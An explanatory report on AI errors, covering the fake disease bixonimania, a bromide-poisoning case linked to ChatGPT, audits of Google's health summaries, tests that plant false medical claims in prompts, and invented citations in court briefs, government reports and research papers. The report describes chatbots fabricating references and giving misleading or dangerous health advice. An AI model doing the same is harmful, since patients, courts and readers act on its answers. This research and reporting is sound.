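A chatbot can give dangerous health advice without inventing anything. It can repeat false information from a web page, as several chatbots did about an eye condition called bixonimania. It can also give an answer that is true for one purpose and harmful for another, which is probably what happened to a man who replaced the salt in his food with sodium bromide. Both cases became famous and were exaggerated as people retold them. Measuring how often health answers go wrong requires experiments, and the results depend heavily on whether the model is tested alone or with a person asking the questions.

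### An eye condition that never existed

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made up a condition in which too much blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she had been teaching students where language models get their training data and wanted an example she could follow from a web page to a chatbot's answer. Her team published two blog posts, then put two papers on a preprint server, a site for studies that no journal has reviewed.

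Anyone who opened the papers could have seen that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and neither the author's university nor its city exists. The ending "-mania" is used in psychiatry, not eye medicine. The methods section stated that the entire paper was made up, including its 50 participants, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

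Chatbots presented the condition as real anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named bixonimania, while others only described eyelid symptoms. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies first, and bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen. A real patient would therefore probably have heard about real conditions first.

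The chatbots' answers about bixonimania matched what people had written about it, so this was a contextual failure in which the systems treated a parody as research. The chatbots may still have invented some details. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* mentions a claim that the condition affects one person in 90,000. A chatbot may have copied that figure from the fake papers, which contained bogus statistics, but if the figure wasn't in them, the chatbot made it up.

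Osmanovic Thunström attributes the answers to training, because developers train models on Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. But the timing suggests that at least the earliest answers came from live search. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and the first paper on 26 April. Developers usually need months to turn newly collected text into a released model, while a search engine can find a new page within days. Taking down a page can stop a search from finding it, but doesn't remove anything a model has already learned.

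People repeated the claim too. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, November 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. Patients with more severe dark circles spent more time at screens, and the article's discussion supports this finding by citing the fake disease bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition.

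The journal, Cureus, retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after Nature asked about it. Its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and says that the authors disagree with it. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the article made chatbots more likely to treat bixonimania as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but she gives no measurements.

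By 2026 some chatbots had changed their answers. Gadget Review reported that ChatGPT described the condition as "made-up" but still sometimes called it a "proposed subtype". Copilot called it "not widely recognized", which wrongly implies that some doctors recognise it. More systems gave corrected answers after Nature published an article about the experiment in April. As in Full Fact's before-and-after tests, the answers may have improved only because a correct page now existed.

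A viral thread in May 2026 claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The essay *Bixonimania* traces the number to OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about any health topic each day. AI Productivity's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease. ChatGPT Said It Was Real* suggested that roughly 40 million people could have received the false information. Nobody has published a count of how many people did receive it.

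The thread also cited a BMJ Open study in which chatbots gave misleading answers nearly half the time, but left out that the researchers had designed the prompts to elicit bad answers. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, probably describes the same study and reports that a fifth of the answers from five chatbots fell into a more severe category, "highly problematic". The essay that corrects the thread wrongly puts the Cureus retraction nearly two years after publication, when the gap was 16 months.

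### Sodium bromide instead of salt

A 60-year-old man went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. A blood test seemed to show too much chloride because the machine misread bromide as chloride. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, over 230 times the upper limit of the normal range.

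In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doctors describe a patient who had read that table salt, or sodium chloride, is bad for people. He noticed that all the advice was about sodium, and decided to experiment on himself by giving up chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He developed bromism, or bromide poisoning, and recovered during a three-week stay in hospital.

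Bromide and chloride are chemically similar, so one can replace the other in some products. The doctors think the answer the man read was probably about a use such as cleaning, where the swap may work well. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* explains that the swap is dangerous in food because bromide builds up in the body over time and impairs nerve cells. The statement "chloride can be replaced with bromide" can therefore be true and well sourced, yet lead someone planning a meal to poison themselves.

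Whether ChatGPT made a serious mistake depends on what the man asked. If he typed "What can replace chloride?", the answer was incomplete, and a careful adviser would have asked what the replacement was for. If he said he wanted something to eat, ChatGPT clearly failed to use the context he had given. The doctors don't have the conversation and write that they will never know with certainty what ChatGPT told him. They infer from the dates that he used version 3.5 or 4.0.

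"A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence" describes a man who developed bromide poisoning after replacing table salt with sodium bromide. He said he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. When his doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. The test makes the man's account believable but can't show what he read.

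Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises the New York Post for sensationalising the report with a headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice". OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition and users should not rely on the output as their only source of facts.

Newer chatbots seem to handle the question better. Illingworth (2026) put it to four of them in October 2026 and reported the results in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*. None repeated the bromide mistake, although Illingworth found that their answers left things out. This was one writer's informal test, so it can't show that the mistake has become rare.

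Such a detailed record is unusual. Menczer argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) that users have no channel for reporting harm from AI health advice and that independent researchers can't measure it.

### Google's health summaries

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving people dangerous health misinformation. Google then removed several of the summaries, according to eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* (2026). Removing them protects people who type the same queries, but not necessarily those who word them differently.

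Google defended the feature as a whole, saying that it reviews and improves AI Overviews, that they rely on reputable sources, and that its own clinicians assess disputed cases (Observatorio Global UDLAP, *Google removes some of its AI summaries*). It also said that the summaries tell people when it is important to seek expert advice, which the Guardian disputed in a later article by Gregory, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. In November, health charities including Liver UK (2026), Cancer Research UK and the British Heart Foundation asked the British government to set safety standards for AI-generated health information and monitor its effects on patients.

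In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of AI Overviews. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing chatbots. Physicians had written separate marking criteria for each question. An answer might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. A language model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers. On a sample that physicians had also marked, its marks matched the physicians' slightly more closely than the physicians' marks matched each other.

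Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost, so the low scores don't mean that most of the answers were false. The Overviews averaged 283 words, and the physicians had written their criteria for somewhat longer chatbot replies, so a short but sensible summary could score badly.

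The results on harmful claims are more worrying. For 2,065 of the answers, the criteria named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of these Overviews, 22.2% made at least one such claim, which is about 458 answers, or 13% of all those marked. Agnoli and colleagues write that Overviews include inaccurate or misleading information a fifth of the time, but that figure comes only from questions on which physicians had anticipated an error.

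The Overviews did well on emergencies. They referred people to care with appropriate urgency for 94.9% of 413 emergency questions, but failed to do so for about 21.

The evidence gave less support to Google's defence of its sources. The Overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages among Google's top five search results, and relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on government and academic sites. The cited pages also scored lower on four of six measures of credibility, though the differences were small. Cited pages supported an estimated 57% of the cited statements that the researchers could check. For example, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped its head, the Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

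Citation quality was almost unrelated to answer quality. The correlation between how well the citations supported an Overview and its score on the physicians' criteria was 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1. Overviews without any sources scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness combined, and those with sources scored 39.2%. The quality of the cited pages, measured with two checklists, was also only weakly correlated with the score (0.10 for one checklist and −0.05 for the other).

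Agnoli and colleagues suggest several explanations. The model may answer mostly from its training, or the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that match. The pages may also be out of date. The study can't separate these causes, but it shows that a health answer with a long list of links is no more likely to be right than one with none.

### False details in the prompt

A prompt can also contain false medical information, which works much like a false premise. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues added invented clinical details to notes written by doctors and asked six models to interpret the notes. The models often elaborated on the false details. Changes to the set-up reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, according to Live Science.

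That experiment is a stress test. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classes it among those that do not mimic real use, because the researchers deliberately misrepresented the facts. Real medical notes contain mistakes too, but nobody has chosen them to mislead a model. The experiment therefore shows how a model may fail when a note is wrong, but not how often that happens in a clinic.

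Omar and colleagues followed it with a far larger study in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026. They gave 20 models, some of them built for medicine, more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims. (Another account, HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), gives nine models and over a million prompts.) The claims appeared in hospital discharge notes, short simulated cases and social media posts. For the discharge notes, the researchers inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real notes. In one, a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet was advised to "drink cold milk".

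The wording of a claim affected whether the models accepted it. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* found that rewriting claims to include common fallacies usually made the models less likely to accept them. Appeals to authority and "slippery slope" arguments, which warn that one step will lead to disaster, made acceptance more likely. Larger models tended to resist false claims better, with exceptions. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, told HealthExec in *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* that models can treat confident medical language as true by default. This may help explain why models accepted bixonimania, since the papers about it looked like research despite their absurd content.

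An error count also leaves out how serious each error is. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They sorted the errors by severity because an invented reference and an invented treatment protocol count equally in a hallucination rate, although a dentist might use the protocol on a patient.

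### When a person does the asking

In all these tests, the researchers wrote or selected the text the model received, whereas someone who is ill has to decide what to mention and then what to do with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) measured how much difference this makes.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups each used a different model, and the control group could use whatever they normally would, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers.

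When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in at most 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and they were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

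| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave the model only part of the relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often. Choosing among the suggestions was hard because the models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were correct.

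The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model advised a participant in Britain to call Australia's emergency number.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these problems well. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while people using it scored under 20% on the scenario. Current products may do better than these results suggest, since all three models date from 2024 and users may get better questions from newer ones. The participants were also only imagining an illness. People with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or fear might keep them from doing so.

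The study does not show that chatbots are useless for health questions, because testing whether someone picks the right condition from a list doesn't measure chatbots' other benefits. According to Menczer, these include explanations in plain language, help at any hour and better access for people who face language or literacy barriers.

Systems built for health may also do better than general chatbots. Diaz (2026) reports in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* that, in a Nature study, Google's health agent outperformed the general-purpose Gemini on personal health tasks, but 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps.

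Another Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). This is encouraging, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home has no physician watching. Google's parent company also paid for the study, which had no comparison group, and having no stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%.

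## How do invented references get into courts, government reports and science?

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta point out in *Fabricated citations* (2026), a letter in The Lancet, that a writer who cites a source asserts that it exists and that it supports the claim. Most readers trust both assertions because they assume that the author has read the source or that an editor has looked it up. They therefore give an invented reference the authority of the document it appears in. A chatbot's false sentence, for example, looks like an official finding when it appears with a footnote in a government report.

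Models can easily invent references because the form of a reference is predictable even when its content isn't. An invented reference gets into a brief or report only when a person accepts it and puts their name to the document, and most professions make that person responsible for checking it. Later writers may then copy the reference without looking for the source, as happened with bixonimania, a fake disease that a medical journal article cited as real.

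### Invented cases in court

The first such court case to become famous was Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline in New York. The plaintiff's lawyers had limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, records that he sanctioned them for "doubling down" as well as for the original error.

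The English High Court gave its leading judgment on invented citations in June 2025, in two cases it heard together. In Ayinde v Haringey, a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim against a London council. In Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had not checked it. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, and that the heads of chambers and law firms must make sure they do.

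Several US federal appeals courts ruled on invented citations in 2026. The heaviest sanction came in June from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. In a deportation case, Lnu v. Blanche, it suspended for six months two immigration lawyers, Mike Sethi and William Rounds, who had filed briefs with invented cases. They admitted that they had not checked citations supplied by unlicensed brief writers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*, but they called the errors typographical and denied that AI had caused them. The judges replied that the source of the errors ultimately didn't matter, since lawyers can make up cases without advanced technology, according to a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' report, InternetUA's *У США суд жорстоко покарав адвокатів за вигадані справи, створені ШІ* (2026).

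The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. For two years they must also disclose any use of generative AI in their filings. In *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals then extended Sethi's suspension to the immigration courts, also for six months, and in October it made that decision a precedent. For an immigration lawyer, being barred from those courts is probably a far heavier penalty than the fine.

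Courts have repeatedly reduced or increased penalties depending on how honest the lawyer was afterwards. Vaquill, a legal data company that sells to lawyers, quotes several of the orders. In Fletcher v. Experian, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. The largest sum against a US lawyer in the database is about $110,000, in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, where the lawyers deleted the fake cases from a brief but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported. The judge called this a cover-up.

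Invented citations harm people other than the lawyer who signs the filing. Judge Linda Kevins of New York's Supreme Court warned in January that invented opinions waste the other side's and the court's time and money, and may damage the reputations of the judges falsely named as having written them. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). Others lose their client's case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended one case as a sanction, and in October ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

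Court filings can contain invented testimony as well as invented cases. ChatGPT made up police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, and New Mexico's highest court fined the lawyer who had filed it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Anyone can look for a case in a legal database within a minute, but someone has to go through the trial record to catch invented testimony.

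### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025 because he wanted to know whether hallucinations were a problem for the courts. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An allegation by the other side isn't enough, although he includes a few unconfirmed cases at his discretion. The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

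*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Vaquill analysed the 1,492 US entries in the database on 12 October and found that 885, or 59%, concerned people representing themselves, while 587 involved a lawyer. Only 116 of those 587 entries recorded a professional sanction. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

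The quarterly total for all countries and parties now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and thinks the overall number is small, "all things considered".

The decline may be smaller than it looks. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, but it held only 117 decisions from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise as Charlotin finds more cases. Judges also rule weeks or months after a filing, so an improvement in the tools would take time to show up in the figures.

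US federal courts apply the same basic rule to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. Under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules, whoever signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. But people without a lawyer have no licence to lose, so the threat of suspension that deters Sethi's colleagues does not deter them. They often have no subscription to a legal database either, and for many of them the alternative to a chatbot is no legal help at all.

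### Real cases that do not say what the brief claims

Charlotin's database separates fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresentations of real cases. The entry for Mata lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. Misrepresentations are harder to catch because a search confirms that the case exists, so someone has to read the case to find the error.

A corrected brief can still misdescribe the cases it cites, as happened in Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted having used an AI tool to revise the brief without verifying its citations, and filed a new version the next day. The new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so each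 passage now looked like an honest paraphrase of a real decision (Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*).

Retrieval doesn't solve this problem, since a tool can find the right case and still misstate it. AI products sold by legal publishers gave false or misgrounded answers 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Those products have changed since the study's tests, but lawyers who use such tools still get caught. In an April 2026 case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, from the publisher of the Westlaw database, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. ChatGPT is the tool named most often in US entries about lawyers, but about four in five of those entries don't identify the tool.

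One US state has amended its court rules to require that filings include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, senior lawyers must set clear policies on AI, but the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task.

Judges can penalize some signers of a document and not others. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found in November 2026 that three lawyers had broken conduct rules through a brief that cited invented authorities, but fined only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

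### Government reports and the consultants who write them

In May 2025 a US presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published *Make America Healthy Again*, a report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS tried to find the more than 500 works it cited and reported that seven did not exist. One was a paper on anxiety in teenagers attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who told NOTUS that she hadn't written it. The Washington Post found that some of the links in the references contained a marker that ChatGPT leaves in its output, which is strong evidence that at least some of the references came from ChatGPT.

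NOTUS also found that the report misdescribed real studies. The report cited one as evidence about children's sleep, but the researcher Mariana Figueiro said her team had studied college students. The White House described the problems as "formatting issues". Officials replaced the missing references, and the health department said the substance of the report had not changed.

Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, had to correct a report for the Australian government the same year. The government had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed an automated system that penalises people on unemployment benefits. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. It also contained invented academic papers and a made-up quotation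 from a court judgment. In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a GPT-4o system, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department that commissioned the report said the recommendations stood.

That defence may be true in both cases, but it isn't very reassuring. If a finding still stands after its source is removed, readers can't tell whether other evidence supported it or nobody had relied on the source in the first place.

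Cases reported in 2026 include South Africa's draft national AI policy and a KPMG report about AI. The KPMG report was full of hallucinations, according to Hale (2026) on the technology site TechRadar. The South African draft matters more if its contents become law, but neither case has led to a repayment as well known as Deloitte's.

Professional rules apply to government reports too. US federal guidelines on information quality require agencies to review information before they publish it. The international ethics code for accountants, which binds many of the people at Deloitte and KPMG, forbids them to be knowingly associated with statements made recklessly. But government reports have no equivalent of the opposing lawyer who is paid to find mistakes in a court filing, or the judge who can punish them the same month. A reporter and an academic who happened to recognise a name found the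 invented references in these reports.

### The summer reading list

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books. Ten of them did not exist, though their listed authors were real. One was *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly a climate novel by Isabel Allende. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the same supplement.

A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had produced the supplement for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. Buscaglia used a chatbot for the list and admitted that he hadn't checked the result. King Features had a policy against AI-generated content but did not catch the false titles. The Sun-Times published the supplement without having its own editors read it, because it assumed that King Features had done so. It also omitted the label telling readers that the pages came from outside the newsroom.

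At least three people or organisations could therefore have stopped the list by searching for one title on a bookshop's website. Buscaglia relied on the chatbot, and each company relied on the one before it. The Sun-Times had lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts that spring, which may help explain why it didn't review the section, though a fully staffed paper might also have skipped reviewing a bought-in summer supplement. King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia, and the Sun-Times removed the section from its digital edition and promised to review outside material.

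Under the Society of Professional Journalists' code, journalists should take responsibility for the accuracy of their work and verify information before releasing it. The code is voluntary, and it has no rule on who must verify a finished page that a newspaper buys.

### How many invented references are in the research literature?

Science has better tools for answering this question than law or journalism, because large public indexes list most of the works a researcher might cite. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, which holds mainly journal articles. They searched for each title in two indexes, removed items that weren't academic works and looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

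Some genuine references fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes, so Zhao and colleagues measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before ChatGPT. If 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025 (hypothetical figures), they would attribute the extra 0.4% to hallucination, without deciding which references were fake. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. From this they projected 146,932 invented references for the whole of 2025.

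In the Lancet letter, Topaz and colleagues audited papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in nearly the same medical collection and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

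Both studies found a steep rise from mid-2024, but one estimate is 27 times the other. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' medical sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,390 invented references per 10,000 papers. The Lancet audit found 51 per 10,000 papers in late 2025, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University.

The audit probably counted too few invented references. It excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which invented works often lack. Practical Neurology notes that the researchers also estimated how many of the references they flagged were actually invented, but not how many invented references they missed. Zhao and colleagues' method could count too many, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would look like hallucination. The true figure for medicine probably lies between the two. Neither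 study shows that a language model produced any particular reference, and paper mills, which sell fake research, also invent references.

Studies of computer science conferences count papers instead:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences. They confirmed at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025.
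- Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found that about one in 20 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences had at least two likely inventions. They counted only works that don't exist or whose author lists are substantially wrong.
- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 17 invented references in the 2026 proceedings of the main conference on computing education, up from 3 the year before.

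Most affected papers contain only one or two invented references, so the typical case is an otherwise genuine paper whose author accepted a few suggested references without reading them. Zhao and colleagues found that affected arXiv papers had senior authors who had published 62% less before 2023 than those on comparable papers. Inexperienced researchers know fewer of the works in their field, so they are less likely to notice an invented one.

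Existing checks stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% pass arXiv's moderation. They also looked at the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85% of the invented ones were still there. Some invented references now have their own entries in Google Scholar, because the site lists works that other papers cite. A careful author who looks one up may therefore find an entry that seems to confirm the work exists.

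### False alarms

Audits can also wrongly count references as invented. In January 2026, a preprint by İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models were "phantoms" that led nowhere. After a reader's question, İlter checked again and withdrew the figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (İlter, 2026). The software had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined web identifiers to the words after them, so valid identifiers did not work. None of the 939 references it had labelled phantoms was fabricated.

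İlter then read the references from the papers' source files and checked the doubtful ones by hand. This time 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated, 11 of them in two papers. Nine of the 13 combined real and invented details. One gave the correct identifier for a well-known paper, Self-Refine, but listed made-up authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A program that only tests whether the identifier works would have accepted it.

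Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free detection tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand. Thirty-three of the references were invented or otherwise seriously faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references caught, out of 33 | Genuine references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
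| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

In real bibliographies, where almost every reference is genuine, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags. At Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv, 39 of 10,000 references would be invented. HalluCiteChecker, the tool with the fewest false alarms, would catch about 21 of them and wrongly flag about 2,800 genuine references. The tool's error rates are rough because the test used only three documents, but Sakai and colleagues got a similar result. Their software flagged 2,950 papers, and a manual check confirmed 295. A single flag in a paper was weak evidence of an invented reference, but most papers with four or more flags did contain one.

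### What journals and conferences now do

ACL, a leading language-technology conference, rejected more than 100 already accepted papers in 2026 because they cited works that don't exist. Software flagged suspicious references, and senior reviewers confirmed each one, which is essential given the software's false-alarm rates. The chairs require authors to confirm by hand that every source exists and is relevant (ACL). The machine-learning conference ICLR treats invented references as a breach of its ethics code. EMNLP, another language-technology conference, has the detection company GPTZero check every reference, and may reject a paper and bar its authors for up to two years over a single one that can't be verified.

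arXiv has the strictest general rule. Since May 2026, authors who submit unchecked model output, including invented references, have risked a year's suspension. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", and that some authors will then have to get about three papers through peer review elsewhere before arXiv treats them normally again. Co-authors normally share responsibility for the whole paper. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

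Medical publishers have been slower to act. According to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit by Topaz and colleagues, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles at the time of the audit. The university also reported that other papers had already cited some of the fabricated references, and that some appeared in systematic reviews that inform patient care.

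Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because an author may have copied a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using AI. In a survey that Tay cites, 41.5% of 97 researchers said they pasted in ready-made reference entries without checking them. The signing rule still rightly makes authors responsible for these entries, since looking up a title takes less time than writing the sentence that cites it. But a year's suspension seems too harsh for one copied entry, and arXiv's requirement of incontrovertible evidence should protect most authors who make this mistake.

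Software can also prevent invented references. According to Tay, academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind probably retrieve real records and label them, have the model cite only the labels, and use ordinary code to reject any label that isn't in the retrieved set. Tay tested 100 references from the two tools and found no invented ones, though several had the wrong year or journal. The code doesn't check whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it, so an author who uses these tools still has to read the paper.

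## How often are the answers wrong?

Audits from 2025 and 2026 found overall failure rates of about 7% to 45% for chatbots and AI summaries. The rates differ mostly because the auditors counted different things. Some counted answers that could mislead a reader, others counted answers that repeated a known falsehood, and others counted statements that the linked pages don't support.

### Ordinary questions about the news

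The largest audit of chatbots' answers to everyday news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked them in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and the organisers didn't consider difficulty when choosing them. Some broadcasters added local questions, bringing the total to over 3,000 answers, but the main results cover 2,709 answers to the shared questions. The 271 journalists who graded the answers didn't know which chatbot had written them.

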